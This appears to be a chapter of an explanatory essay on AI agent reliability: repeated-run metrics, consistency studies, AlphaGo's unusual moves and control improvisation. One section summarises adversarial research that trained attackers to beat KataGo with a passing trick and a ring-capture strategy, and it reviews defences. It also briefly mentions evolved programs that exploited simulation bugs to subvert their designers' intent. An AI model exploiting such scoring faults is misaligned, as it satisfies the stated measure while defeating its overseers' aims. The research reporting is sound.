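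Researchers write this measure as pass^k. It is easy to confuse with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, which for the same agent is 99.999999%. Princeton's *Key Findings* reports a substantial gap between the two for all the models tested. Pass@k suits a programmer who can generate eight versions of a program, test them and keep one that works. It is misleading for an agent that pays refunds, because the money goes out before anyone can choose the best attempt.

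If failures are independent, the chance that an agent succeeds in all eight runs of a task is its success rate on that task raised to the eighth power. Averaging the success rate across tasks before doing this calculation gives the wrong answer. For example, an agent that always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and never on the tenth has an average success rate of 0.9. Applying the formula to that average gives eight perfect runs on 43% of tasks, but the agent achieves them on 90%. If failures share a cause, such as a faulty update, they tend to occur together, which makes unbroken series of successes more common but also means more failures on the days when something goes wrong.

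To have a 90% chance of eight successes in a row, an agent needs a success rate of about 98.7% on each attempt. Rabanser and colleagues think that agents working alone in high-stakes settings need between 99.9% and 99.999%. Even at 99.9%, an agent that handles 1,000 refunds has about a 37% chance of getting them all right.

### The same outcome by a different path

An agent can reach the same result on every run but take different actions to get there. The delivery robot achieved the same outcome on each trip, although it crossed the forecourt on some trips and used the footpath on others. Rabanser and colleagues measure this variation in two ways, by comparing how often each type of action occurs and by comparing the order of the actions.

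Suppose the refund agent looks up the customer, looks up the order, checks the policy and pays. On the next run, it looks up the order before the customer. The mix of actions is identical, so it scores 1. For the order of actions, the metric counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into the other, then divides by the length of the longer sequence. Here, two changes over four steps give a score of 0.5. The models in the study were much more consistent in which actions they took than in the order they took them.

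Variation in an agent's steps matters more in some kinds of work than in others. Thousands of refunds are easier to audit if the agent always follows the same steps, and a new order of steps can bring new ways to fail. But Rabanser and colleagues say that path consistency may be less desirable in open-ended creative work, and they let users leave it out of the score. They add that an agent that follows a rigid sequence may adapt less well than one that tries different routes.

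In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) looked at paths in more detail. He gave six models 19 tasks, such as finding a free slot in a calendar or valuing an inventory, and ran each task ten times per model, 1,140 runs in all. The tools were simulations that always returned the same answer to the same request, so they could not cause variation. The temperature was 1.0, a common default, so variation could still come from deliberate random sampling.

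The models usually called the same tools in the same order, with an average similarity of 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The details they gave the tools, such as dates and search phrases, were less consistent, with a similarity of 0.69. The final messages to the user matched word for word less than 5% of the time. The similarity of the details given to the tools was 0.52 on four deliberately vague tasks, such as a request for help preparing for tomorrow's meetings, compared with 0.72 on the clearly specified tasks. When two runs diverged, 60% of the time it was within the first two steps.

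Yagubyan also found that runs were more often correct when the agent used its tools in a consistent order. Where the similarity of the order was at least 0.90, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% elsewhere. Differences in the details were not significantly linked to correctness, probably because many made no practical difference, like writing "alice" for "Alice" in a search that ignores capitals. He proposes comparing the order of tools as an easy way to spot unreliable agents when the correct answers are unknown.

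The link Yagubyan found between consistency and correctness is weaker evidence than it looks, because his marking scheme required certain tools. A run that skipped one could both lower the similarity score and be marked incorrect. The correlation was also modest, at 0.32, and the models were already old when the study appeared in April 2026. His check would also pass an agent that chose the same wrong tool every time.

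### Where repeated runs disagree

Variation may also be concentrated in a few tasks. *CONTRACTBENCH* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 33 tasks in which they had to reuse something a tool had given them, such as a login token, before it expired and without changing a character. In one example, an agent receives three download links that expire after 10, 30 and 60 seconds, and each download takes 8 seconds. The agent can finish all three if it starts with the link that expires soonest, but that link will have expired if the agent leaves it until last.

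The benchmark uses a simulated clock and fixed random seeds, and the models ran at temperature zero. Wang and colleagues examined 733 model-task pairs with at least two runs each. In 86.6% of them, every run gave the same result. Eight tasks accounted for most of the disagreement in the rest. They attribute this disagreement to decisions about timing, such as whether to wait or retry when a service has limited the number of requests. That explanation fits most of the eight tasks, but in one the agents lost track of a long chain of calculations, and in another the software could cut off a long token.

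The high rate of agreement includes many repeated failures. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the 38 models in the full comparison, passed 77.8% of its runs. Several small models passed none, and there was one task that every model failed.

The result suggests that repeated runs are most useful for tasks that depend on waiting, retrying or meeting a deadline, which may need many runs before their success rate is clear. More runs of a task with a steady outcome reveal little, but testers can only find out which tasks are steady by running each one several times.

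### Scattered errors and fixed errors

Two agents with the same success rate can also differ in how they fail. Suppose each answers a multiple-choice question ten times, and the right answer is A. One agent chooses A four times and B six times. The other chooses A four times and B, C and D twice each. Both are right 40% of the time, but the first repeats the same mistake while the second's mistakes vary.

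Statisticians separate these patterns by splitting the average error into bias and variance. Bias is the distance between the agent's average answer and the right one, and variance is the scatter of its answers around that average. Here, each answer becomes four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for each of the others. The first agent's average is (0.4, 0.6, 0, 0), and the right answer is (1, 0, 0, 0). The squared distance between the two is 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72, which is the bias term, and the variance is 0.48. The second agent has a bias term of 0.48 and a variance of 0.72. The total error is 1.2 in both cases, but variance makes up 40% of it for the first agent and 60% for the second.

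*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) calls this share of the error "incoherence" and measures it by repeatedly giving models the same tasks, including multiple-choice questions and programming problems. It finds that failures become more incoherent the longer models spend reasoning and acting. The effect of model size depends on the experiment, but in several settings larger models are more incoherent than smaller ones. The paper predicts that failures of advanced AI will sometimes look like industrial accidents, and less often like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

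Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when behaviour is no more erratic. If a model's bias term falls from 0.72 to 0.24 and its variance stays at 0.48, its incoherence rises from 40% to 67%, even though the model has improved. The measure also gives every wrong answer the same weight. An agent that usually makes harmless slips but occasionally deletes a customer's records might have high incoherence, but that would not make the deletion any less serious. Questions with known answers also may not reveal what goal, if any, a model would pursue over a long task.

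There is also evidence that an agent's seemingly random failures on a task often involve the same error. Toloka, a company that sells data and testing services to AI developers, compared failed runs on tasks that a model sometimes passes. Its *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* reports that in about 74% of these cases for GPT and Claude models, every failing run got the same field wrong in the same way. Toloka also reports that between 93% and 99% of the tasks that a model always failed remained failures after an upgrade. These are a vendor's own figures, but they suggest that engineers should compare failed runs with one another before dismissing a failure as bad luck.

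### What one failed run can show

Suppose the refund agent handles a complaint once and pays the wrong customer. It may have a defect that makes it do this every time. It may normally succeed on this complaint but have failed this time because of an unlucky choice of words early in the run. Or its surroundings may have caused the failure, such as a slow database that returned an incomplete record. One run isn't enough to distinguish between these causes, since even an agent with a 90% success rate fails once in every ten attempts on average.

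Repeating the run helps if the engineers keep the surroundings constant, as Yagubyan did with simulated tools and Wang and colleagues did with a simulated clock. An agent with a 90% success rate would fail all five runs only once in 100,000 sets of five, so five failures point to a systematic cause. Five successes are much weaker evidence, because the same agent has a 59% chance of succeeding five times in a row, and an agent with a 99% success rate has a 95% chance. If the failure disappears when the surroundings are kept constant, the engineers can restore the slow database and see whether the failure returns.

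Even when an agent fails a task on every run, the test may be at fault. The 24 airline tasks that Rabanser and colleagues left out had wrong answer keys, ambiguous instructions or similar errors, so an agent could handle one correctly and still fail the automatic check every time. Agents were much more accurate on the 26 sound tasks than on the full set of 50, but not reliably more consistent. Someone therefore has to read the record of a repeated failure to find out whether the agent or the test was wrong.

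Run-to-run variation can also make a repair look better than it is. Wang and colleagues took 42 runs that GPT-5.1 had failed and had the model try again. It passed 6 with no hint, 8 with a hint that named the kind of error it had made, and 5 with a deliberately wrong hint. Wang and colleagues present the gap of 7.1 percentage points between the right and wrong hints as evidence that the hints carry useful information. But that gap is three runs, half as many as passed on the retry with no hint.

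## AlphaGo's strange moves against Lee Sedol, good and bad

Repeating a task shows how much an agent's behaviour varies, but not whether a particular unusual action was a good idea. Two games of Go that AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in March 2016 show how hard that can be to judge. A strange move helped AlphaGo win one of them, but it also played strange moves in the game it lost.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Each tries to control more of the board, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by completely surrounding it. AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, won four of its five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional who had won 18 world titles.

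### How the program chose its moves

Early in a game of Go, a player has more than 300 legal moves, and each allows hundreds of replies, so AlphaGo could not examine every sequence. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* describes the two neural networks that AlphaGo relied on. The policy network narrows down the moves to consider, and the value network estimates the probability of winning from a given position. DeepMind first trained the policy network on expert games, so the probability it gives a move is roughly the chance that a strong human would play it.

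A search combines the two. AlphaGo repeatedly tried out sequences of moves from the current position, and at each step it followed the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average result so far of the sequences that began with this move, P is the policy network's probability for the move, N is the number of tries from this position, n is the number of those tries that used this move, and c is a constant. The second part of the formula is a bonus that favours human-looking moves and shrinks as the search tries them. If c is 1 and the search has made 100 tries, an untried move gets a bonus of 3 if its P is 0.3, but only 0.001 if its P is 0.0001. The search therefore tries a move that humans hardly ever play only a few times, unless its results are good. When search time ran out, AlphaGo played the move it had tried most often.

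### Game 2: a strong move that looked like a mistake

In the second game, AlphaGo's move 37 was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an enemy stone. It was on the fifth line from the edge, where players are conventionally taught not to play this move because it lets the opponent take a large area along the side. In *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis (2026), recalls that professional commentators initially thought it was a mistake, but that about 100 moves later the stone was in exactly the right position for AlphaGo to win.

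Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* gives move 37 a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used. A player quoted by Google Arts & Culture explains that AlphaGo itself calculated this figure as the chance that a human player would choose the move. This is P in the formula above, while Q measures how good the move is. Bailey, in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, reasons that Q must have been very high to outweigh such a low P. She also notes that the search used random sampling, so it is unclear whether the same trained program would have played the move again.

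Analysis by another program is better evidence that move 37 was good than AlphaGo's win, because a player can win despite a bad move. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo, a later Go program, would have exchanged one pair of moves first and then played the same move.

### Game 4: strange moves that were mistakes

AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half of the fourth game, according to the match log *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016). At move 78, Lee played a wedge, a stone placed between two of AlphaGo's. AlphaGo made a mistake at move 79 in reply and never recovered. It resigned after 180 moves.

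During the game, nobody could be sure that AlphaGo was playing badly. *Alphago deepmind go match 4 result*, a news report from that day, describes commentators wondering whether AlphaGo's baffling moves were errors or another unusual strategy that would eventually work, like those they had seen succeed earlier in the week.

The program's own estimate did not reveal the problem right away either. WGBH's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016) quotes Hassabis's posts during the game. He first wrote that AlphaGo "thought" it was doing well until move 87, then clarified that he meant only the output of the value network. The output was around 70% at move 79 and "dived" at move 87, so for eight moves anyone reading it would have believed that AlphaGo was ahead.

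DeepMind gives Lee's move 78 the same probability as move 37, 1 in 10,000. A post in the forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* (2016) suggests that the search would hardly have examined such an unlikely move before Lee played it. But AlphaGo could search the position again after Lee played it, and it still chose a bad reply. DeepMind's developers later suggested that the right reply may have been too deep in the tree of possible continuations for the search to reach, or that training may have included too few similar positions. They reported that a newer version answered move 78 correctly and kept its advantage.

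Lee's move may not have been sound. In the same discussion, started by apetresc (2016), a strong amateur reported that two commentators could find no way to make the wedge work if AlphaGo answered correctly. The Chinese professional Gu Li had reportedly called it divine. Both reactions are reasonable, because a move that fails against the correct reply can still be the best practical chance against an opponent who will not find that reply.

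### Surprise is a reason to check

Rarity and surprise could not distinguish the good episode in game 2 from the bad one in game 4. Each game contained a 1 in 10,000 move, and AlphaGo's play puzzled professionals in both. Telling the episodes apart required looking further ahead. The rest of game 2 and KataGo's analysis supported move 37, whereas the rest of game 4 and DeepMind's improved version suggested that move 79 was a mistake. At move 79, AlphaGo was also choosing its moves based on a wrong estimate from its value network.

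In game 5, AlphaGo's move 48 looked to one commentator like a mistake similar to the one in game 4, but Hassabis wrote that it could have been a creative and effective new move. AlphaGo won after 280 moves in a game that was close until the end. The win is consistent with either view, since a player can make a mistake and still win.

Expert surprise is still some evidence that a move is an error. In an invented example, 50 of a program's 1,000 moves are errors, and experts are surprised by 60% of the errors and 10% of the sound moves. They are therefore surprised by 30 errors and 95 sound moves, so a surprising move is an error 24% of the time, compared with 5% for moves in general. Surprising moves deserve a closer look, but most of them are sound, and 20 errors surprise nobody. Surprise becomes a worse guide as a program gets better than the experts, because more of its unfamiliar moves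 are good.

Experts' expectations can also change. A year after the match, the world champion Zhou Ruiyang said that players felt freer and that no move was impossible any more (Google DeepMind, 2017). By then, a move like 37 would have surprised fewer commentators, although it was no better or worse than before.

### A weak player that beats a superhuman program

Later research showed that a Go program's estimate can be wrong far more often than AlphaGo's single loss suggested. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learned by playing against itself. They trained a second program solely to beat it. This attacker played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of each game. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not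 see the numbers inside the network.

The attacker's earliest successful trick relied on how games end. A game of Go ends when both players pass. The attacker left a few hopeless stones in KataGo's territory, KataGo passed without capturing them, and the attacker then passed too. Human players would normally agree to remove such stones, but under the computer scoring rules that KataGo used, an area containing stones of both colours counts for neither player. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after using 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's training.

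The researchers then prevented KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 test games. When they trained a new attacker against the protected version, it found a different weakness. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. With 4,096 visits per move (a measure of how much the program searches), KataGo is much stronger than the best humans, but the ring attack beat it in 97.3% of games. Even with 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, KataGo lost 36 of 50 games.

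The attacker loses to human amateurs. A Go expert on the research team learned the ring strategy by studying the attacker's games, then used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, which is a very large advantage.

KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of a game, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before KataGo lost the ring. This is much stronger evidence of a faulty estimate than AlphaGo's 70%. A player with a sound estimate of 70% would still lose three games out of ten, so AlphaGo's single loss proves little. KataGo lost almost every game, which could not have happened if its 99% estimates were sound.

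The weakness is a functional insufficiency in the sense used for the delivery robot, since nothing in KataGo is broken and every copy has the same fault. Without further training, the attacker also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, and human players have used the strategy against several more. KataGo's support for move 37 is good evidence but not proof, because programs trained in similar ways can share a weakness.

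### Attempts to defend KataGo

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions where a ring attack was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after more training the attacker won 47% of games against the improved KataGo. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two other defences.

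In one of their defences, the researchers trained KataGo to beat the latest attacker, then trained the attacker to beat the new KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. In the other, they trained a Go program that used a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's network builds up its representation of the board from small neighbouring areas, which might explain why it misjudges a large ring. The new program reached the level of top human players, but the ring attack beat it too.

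| Defence | Visits per move | Games won by a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| No passing too early | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| Practice on ring positions, May 2023 version | 4,096 | 47% |
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on ring positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

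Each version faced a different attacker, so the rows can't be used to rank the defences. The December 2023 version lost only 27% of games at 65,536 visits, according to the researchers' summary, *Beyond the Board*. The higher figure for May 2024 came from games against another attacker, so it does not show that KataGo had become weaker.

The defences made attacks harder. After the nine rounds, one new attacker won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 visits but only 4% when it used 4,096. Tseng and colleagues found it easy to protect a program against any fixed attack. But KataGo does not learn the general idea, so a ring of a different size or with different stones inside it can work again. Human beginners can learn the defence from a short explanation. The December 2023 version also lost 91% of games at 512 visits to an unrelated "gift attack", in which KataGo gives away two stones for no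 benefit.

The newest network tested dates from May 2024, so the results do not show how well KataGo resists attack today. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Both groups suggest other training methods that might help, including practice against varied opponents instead of a copy of the same program.

### Programs that evolve solutions

In digital evolution, the same process also produces both unexpected successes and unexpected failures. A computer generates many candidate designs, scores them, and makes altered copies of the best. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers in the field. Some of their programs produced adaptations nobody had expected. Others subverted the researchers' intentions or exposed bugs they had missed in their own code.

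The same process can produce both improvisation and malfunction. Suppose a researcher scores simulated creatures by how far they travel in a minute. One creature develops an unfamiliar but effective way of walking. Another twitches in a way that triggers a fault in the simulated ground, which throws it across the landscape. Both get high scores, and the program copies both, because it measures only distance. Both satisfy the specified purpose, but only the walker serves the aimed purpose. If the researcher repairs the ground and reruns the simulation, only the walker will still travel far.

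The collection is good evidence that many researchers have encountered such surprises, in both forms. It can't show how often they happen or which form is more common, because people contribute stories they find remarkable.

### Why Go is the easy case

Go is a closed context, even though the board has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions. The rules define every legal move, both players can see everything relevant, and no new kind of element can enter partway through a game. AlphaGo chose only among legal moves, so even an inventive move could not break a rule. At the end, the score determines the winner unambiguously.

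The specified purpose and the aimed purpose are therefore almost the same, although the passing trick shows that they can differ even here. KataGo lost games to that trick under the computer rules, but most human players would have judged KataGo the winner. Agreeing on a set of rules beforehand removes this disagreement.

The delivery robot that crosses a church forecourt gets no final score. It may deliver its groceries on time and still have frightened a mourner who never complained, so its detour has to be judged by tests that don't depend on a score. Engineers can set up the board after move 78 and search it again with a better program, but they can't replay the street from the moment the robot turned. Tseng and colleagues add that Go should favour a robust program, because the best programs far surpass humans, an attacker has few possible actions, and programs train by playing against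 an opponent. They expect robustness to be even harder to achieve in more open-ended applications.

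## Musical improvisation by machines, and improvisation within guaranteed limits

Like AlphaGo, jazz musicians can surprise an audience while staying within limits, although their limits are harder to state than the rules of Go. *Control Improvisation* (Fremont, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) turns the jazz player's task into a mathematical problem, so that a designer can guarantee in advance that a machine will stay within its limits.

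The problem came from programs that play variations on a tune. The melodies should follow the conventions of the style, for example by fitting the harmony. Each one should be recognisable as a version of the tune without being an exact copy. The program should also play something different on each run.

Earlier programs improvised without guaranteed limits. The prominent program OMax uses a factor oracle, a chain of states with one link for each note of the original. Following the chain from end to end reproduces the tune, while extra connections let the program jump forwards or backwards and recombine fragments. A low probability of jumping keeps the result close to the original, but only on average. If the program has a 10% chance of jumping at each note, it will copy a 32-note tune exactly about 3% of the time (0.9³²), and on some other runs it will jump so often that the tune is unrecognisable.

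### Hard, soft and random

Fremont and colleagues treat a melody as a string of symbols with a minimum and a maximum length. A robot's route can be described the same way, with each symbol standing for a move north, south, east or west. The designer writes two specifications. The hard specification defines which strings the program may produce, and the set I contains every such string of a permitted length. The soft specification describes the preferred strings, such as melodies that resemble the tune, and the set A contains the strings in I that meet it.

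An improviser is a program that draws strings at random. If D(w) is the probability that it produces the string w, the program must satisfy three constraints:

- Hard constraint: Pr(w ∈ I) = 1
- Soft constraint: Pr(w ∈ A) ≥ 1 − ε
- Randomness: λ ≤ D(w) ≤ ρ for every w in I

Every string must obey the hard specification, but up to a share ε of strings may violate the soft one. The ceiling ρ stops any string from coming up too often, and a floor λ above zero ensures that every permitted string can come up. Music needs only the ceiling, so λ can be zero. A fuzz tester, which feeds random inputs to a program to find bugs, may need a positive λ so that it can generate every permitted input.

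A single melody can break the hard constraint. The soft constraint concerns how often the program produces melodies of a certain kind, so an outsider would need many runs to check it. The designer can calculate that frequency instead, because the designer chose the probabilities of the random draw that produces the variation.

In the paper's worked example, the original is the string 001, every variation has three digits, and the hard specification forbids two adjacent 1s. This rules out 011, 110 and 111 and leaves five strings: 000, 001, 010, 100 and 101. The soft specification asks for strings that differ from 001 in at most one digit. Of the five, 000, 001 and 101 qualify. (The example counts an exact copy as a variation, which a specification for jazz would exclude.)

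### Counting shows what is possible

Suppose a designer wants only close variations, so ε = 0, and wants no string to appear in more than a quarter of runs, so ρ = 1/4. This is impossible, because the three close variations at 25% each account for only 75% of runs. If the designer raises ε to 1/4, the other two strings can make up the remaining 25%. One solution produces 000, 001 and 101 with probability 1/4 each, and 010 and 100 with probability 1/8 each.

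Fremont and colleagues prove that this kind of counting settles every case. Write |I| and |A| for the number of strings in each set. An improviser exists exactly when all of these conditions hold:

- 1/ρ ≤ |I| ≤ 1/λ
- (1 − ε)/ρ ≤ |A|
- |I| − |A| ≤ ε/λ

The first condition requires enough strings for their probabilities to sum to 1 without any exceeding the ceiling, but few enough for each to reach the floor. The second requires enough preferred strings to have a total probability of 1 − ε under the same ceiling. The third requires the less desirable strings to be few enough that each can have a probability of at least λ without their total exceeding ε. When λ is zero, the parts that contain it hold automatically.

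In the example, |I| is 5 and |A| is 3. With ε = 0 and ρ = 1/4, the second condition requires at least four preferred strings, one more than the example has. Raising ε to 1/4 lowers the requirement to three. The designer could then also add a floor of up to 1/8. A floor of 1/6 would be too high, because the two less similar strings would make up at least a third of the runs, and ε limits them to a quarter.

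The smallest possible share of less desirable results is the larger of 1 − ρ|A| and λ(|I| − |A|), so a designer can calculate in advance how much requiring more variety would raise that share. With no floor, lowering the ceiling in the example from 1/3 to 1/4 raises it from zero to 25%. At a ceiling of 1/5 it is 40%, and below 1/5 no improviser exists. Whenever a solution exists, a simple program is enough. It tosses a biased coin to choose between the preferred strings and the rest, then draws evenly from the chosen group.

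Such a program does not yet improvise in the sense used for the delivery robot. Its results are unplanned and stay within limits, but it takes no input, so it does not respond to anything. If the rest of the band changed key, the solo would carry on as before.

### When the surroundings answer back

*Reactive Control Improvisation* (Fremont and Seshia, 2018) extends control improvisation to programs that respond to their surroundings. The program and its surroundings take turns adding a symbol until the string reaches a fixed length. The program must satisfy the hard constraint, the soft constraint and the ceiling ρ whatever symbols the surroundings add, including symbols chosen to make it fail.

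Their example is a counter that starts at zero. The program moves first, and each side has two turns. On each turn, it can add 1 to the counter, subtract 1 or leave it unchanged. The hard specification is that the counter must stay between −2 and 2 throughout, and the soft one is that it should end at zero or more. Of the 81 possible sequences of moves, 69 satisfy the hard specification. However, a hostile opponent can rule out most of these by steering the counter towards an edge, where the program has few safe moves.

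Fremont and Seshia therefore replace the number of permitted sequences with width, the number of sequences that the program can keep available against any opponent. They calculate it backwards from the end of the game. On the program's turn they add the widths that its possible moves lead to, and on the opponent's turn they take the smallest. The 69 sequences have a width of only 4, and the 44 that also end at zero or more have a width of 1.

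The counting conditions then become W(I) ≥ 1/ρ and W(A) ≥ (1 − ε)/ρ, where W is the width. With ε and ρ both at 1/2, the counter problem has a solution. The program tosses a coin to decide whether to move to 1 or −1, and on its second turn it moves back to that value or as close as it can get. The counter ends at zero or more at least half the time, and no sequence has a probability above 1/2. That ceiling cannot be lowered to 1/3, because the worst opponent leaves the program only one sure way to end at zero or more, and that sequence would need a probability of at least 1/2.

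The same method produced a controller for a simulated patrol drone. The drone had to visit four marked cells on a 7 × 7 grid within 30 moves without colliding with a second drone. The soft constraint required a probability of at least 3/4 that it would not visit any marked cell twice. The lowest possible ceiling on the probability of any one route was 2.2 × 10⁻¹², or about 1 in 450 billion. The width condition therefore implies that at least 450 billion acceptable routes stayed open, whatever the second drone did. Fremont and Seshia ran the controller with the PX4 drone autopilot in a simulator, against one opponent that flew towards the patroller whenever it could and another that flew in a fixed loop. The patroller's route past the looping opponent differed between runs.

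The guarantee assumed that the second drone would never enter the four marked cells or one other cell in the centre. If a real drone strayed into one of them, the guarantee would no longer apply. Fremont and Seshia suggest planning for a limited period and then replanning, and they note that new plans may be necessary when an assumption fails.

The theorem shows only that the method gives the best guarantee for the worst case, not the best result against each opponent. In some games, one strategy always succeeds against an opponent who keeps moving up, and a different one always succeeds against an opponent who keeps moving down. A program that does not know which opponent it faces cannot follow both.

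### Routes that differ only on paper

Many of the patrol drone's routes may be nearly the same. Gittis, Vin and Fremont (2022), in *Randomized Synthesis for Diversity and Cost Constraints with Control Improvisation*, describe a security robot that can cross either a large room with a million possible paths or a small one with a thousand. If it chooses evenly among all the paths, each path has a probability of less than one in a million. But the robot enters the large room 99.9% of the time, so a burglar who only needs to know which room to avoid can easily predict its choice.

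Their version lets the designer label each path, for example by the room it crosses, and set a minimum and maximum probability for each label. It also replaces the soft constraint with a limit on average cost. An average reflects how long each route takes, whereas a yes-or-no rule such as "the route should take at most five minutes" treats a six-minute route the same as a six-hour one.

The two additions make it possible to calculate how much a given amount of unpredictability worsens performance. In an invented example, a delivery robot can recharge at one of three stations, and its quickest sets of routes through them average 10, 14 and 20 minutes. The company wants the robot to use each station on at least 20% and at most 50% of trips, so that a thief cannot know which one to wait at. The method of Gittis and colleagues gives the label with the quickest routes as much probability as the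 limits allow, then the next quickest. Here the labels are the stations, which get 50%, 30% and 20%, for an average of 13.2 minutes. The unpredictability adds 3.2 minutes to the average trip compared with always using the quickest station.

Preparing for a hostile opponent can also make a controller too cautious to be useful. *Entropy-Guided Control Improvisation* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Junges and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a regulator that tests a new delivery drone by flying a second drone near it. If the regulator assumes that the new drone might turn round at any moment, the test drone has to keep well away and will test very little. The paper's method can include probabilities based on data, such as how often the new drone turns round at a house, or a range of probabilities where the data are too limited for an exact figure. It can still treat some behaviour as hostile. The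 two drones must never collide, and the test drone must have a probability of at least 0.8 of visiting four houses within 10 minutes. Within those limits, its flight should be as unpredictable as possible.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues measure unpredictability by causal entropy, the average surprise in the program's choices given what has happened so far. A choice between two equally likely moves adds one bit, and a choice among eight adds three. Because entropy is an average, it guarantees less about any single route than the ceiling ρ does. A drone that takes one favourite route half the time and otherwise picks evenly from a million others has the same entropy as a drone that picks evenly from 2,000 routes. Yet anyone who guesses the favourite is right half the time.

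### How hard the calculation is

For simple rules, a computer can count the permitted strings even when there are far too many to list. A checker can enforce the ban on adjacent 1s by reading a string from left to right and storing only whether the last digit was a 1. Such a checker is a deterministic finite automaton, which has a fixed number of states and moves from each state to exactly one next state for any given symbol. The rule permits two strings of length one, three of length two and five of length three, and every later number is the sum of the two before it. Computing the number for length 100 takes 98 additions and gives about 9 × 10²⁰ permitted strings.

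The program also uses the counts to draw each permitted string with equal probability. Three of the five permitted three-digit strings begin with 0, so the program chooses 0 first with probability 3/5 and chooses each later digit in the same way. When both specifications are deterministic automata, the time to solve the whole problem grows only as a fixed power of its size.

The automaton can become very large. To limit how often a melody jumps within its last k notes, the checker must store k yes-or-no facts, which requires 2ᵏ copies of the original chain. For a tune of 100 notes, that means about 100,000 states if k is 10 and about 100 million if k is 20.

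Other kinds of specification make the counting hard. In a nondeterministic automaton, a symbol can lead to several next states, so one string can follow several paths, and the number of paths can exceed the number of strings. Fremont and colleagues prove that the problem is then #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Nobody knows a fast general method for such problems. The paper gives approximate methods for some of the hard cases.

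The reactive version of the problem remains manageable when the requirements are written as deterministic automata, but not when they are written in temporal logic, a notation engineers use for robot instructions such as "visit the depot before the battery runs out". Temporal logic makes the problem PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Fremont and Seshia show that finding even one safe strategy is this hard without any randomness, so the difficulty does not come from requiring varied behaviour.

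### Limits that nobody wrote, or that a program learned

All these guarantees depend on the written specification. The grocery company's four lines did not mention cycle tracks, so if the company used them as the hard specification, a route along a cycle track would be one of the permitted strings. With a probability floor above zero, the robot would have to take that route now and then. The designers could calculate how often, but only if they already knew the route was a problem.

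An improviser that covers every permitted route is useful in a simulator. If the simulation includes cyclists, the improviser will eventually run into them and reveal that a rule about them is missing, whereas a robot that repeats one approved route would never reveal this.

Designers can also let a program learn its limits from examples. *Control Improvisation with Probabilistic Temporal Specifications* (Akkaya, Fremont and colleagues, 2015) describes a lighting controller that could make an empty house look occupied. It learned the residents' habits from electricity records and switched appliances in a similar but varied pattern. The records never showed two appliances switching at the same moment, so the controller did not allow it. The designers added soft constraints on hourly power use. In simulation, the switching patterns resembled the recorded ones and met the formal requirements.

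A limit learned in this way describes what happened in the records and may not be a rule anyone wanted. An unnecessary ban does little harm in lighting, but if the delivery robot learned its limits from a month of ordinary trips, it would treat the church forecourt as forbidden because no trip had crossed one. It might also accept the cycle track because one trip had used it without meeting a bicycle.

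### Climb!, a duet with a self-playing piano

*Climb!* depends much more on qualities that nobody specified than the music that prompted control improvisation, which followed rules its designers could write down. The composer Maria Kallionpää wrote it for a pianist and a Disklavier, a Yamaha grand piano that can move its own keys. According to Kallionpää, the piece's 26 sections form three linked paths, and the pianist's route represents a climb up a mountain.

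*Composing and Realising a Game-like Performance for Disklavier and Electronics* describes how the software recognises certain phrases in the pianist's playing and displays the score as the piece unfolds. Some of these phrases, known as codes, are deliberately difficult, and the route through the piece depends on whether the pianist plays them correctly. Others start a part that the piano plays by itself. In *Climb!*, a description of the piece, Kallionpää (2017) compares such a system to "an invisible chamber music partner".

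Hazzard, Greenhalgh and colleagues studied three professional concert pianists who performed the work, and found that failure occurred at several levels, with very different effects (*Failing With Style*, 2019). Benford, Hazzard and colleagues later used that study in a wider argument about trustworthy autonomous systems (*Five Provocations for a More Creative TAS*, 2023).

| What fails | What follows |
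|---|---|
| A challenge phrase | The piece takes another route. Pianists sometimes played a phrase wrongly on purpose to get there. |
| A phrase that should start the piano's own part | The piano stays silent, and the pianist has to improvise at once to keep the music going. |
| Musical expression, although every phrase works | The performance sounds mechanical unless the pianist adds expression. |
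| Resemblance to the score | The music may be good, but it is no longer a recognisable performance of *Climb!* |
| The whole system | There is no performance. This happened once, and the pianist had to apologise to the audience. |

A soft constraint could address the loss of resemblance in the fourth row, since a designer can define a distance from the score and limit it. The lack of expression in the third row is harder to specify, because every note may be right.

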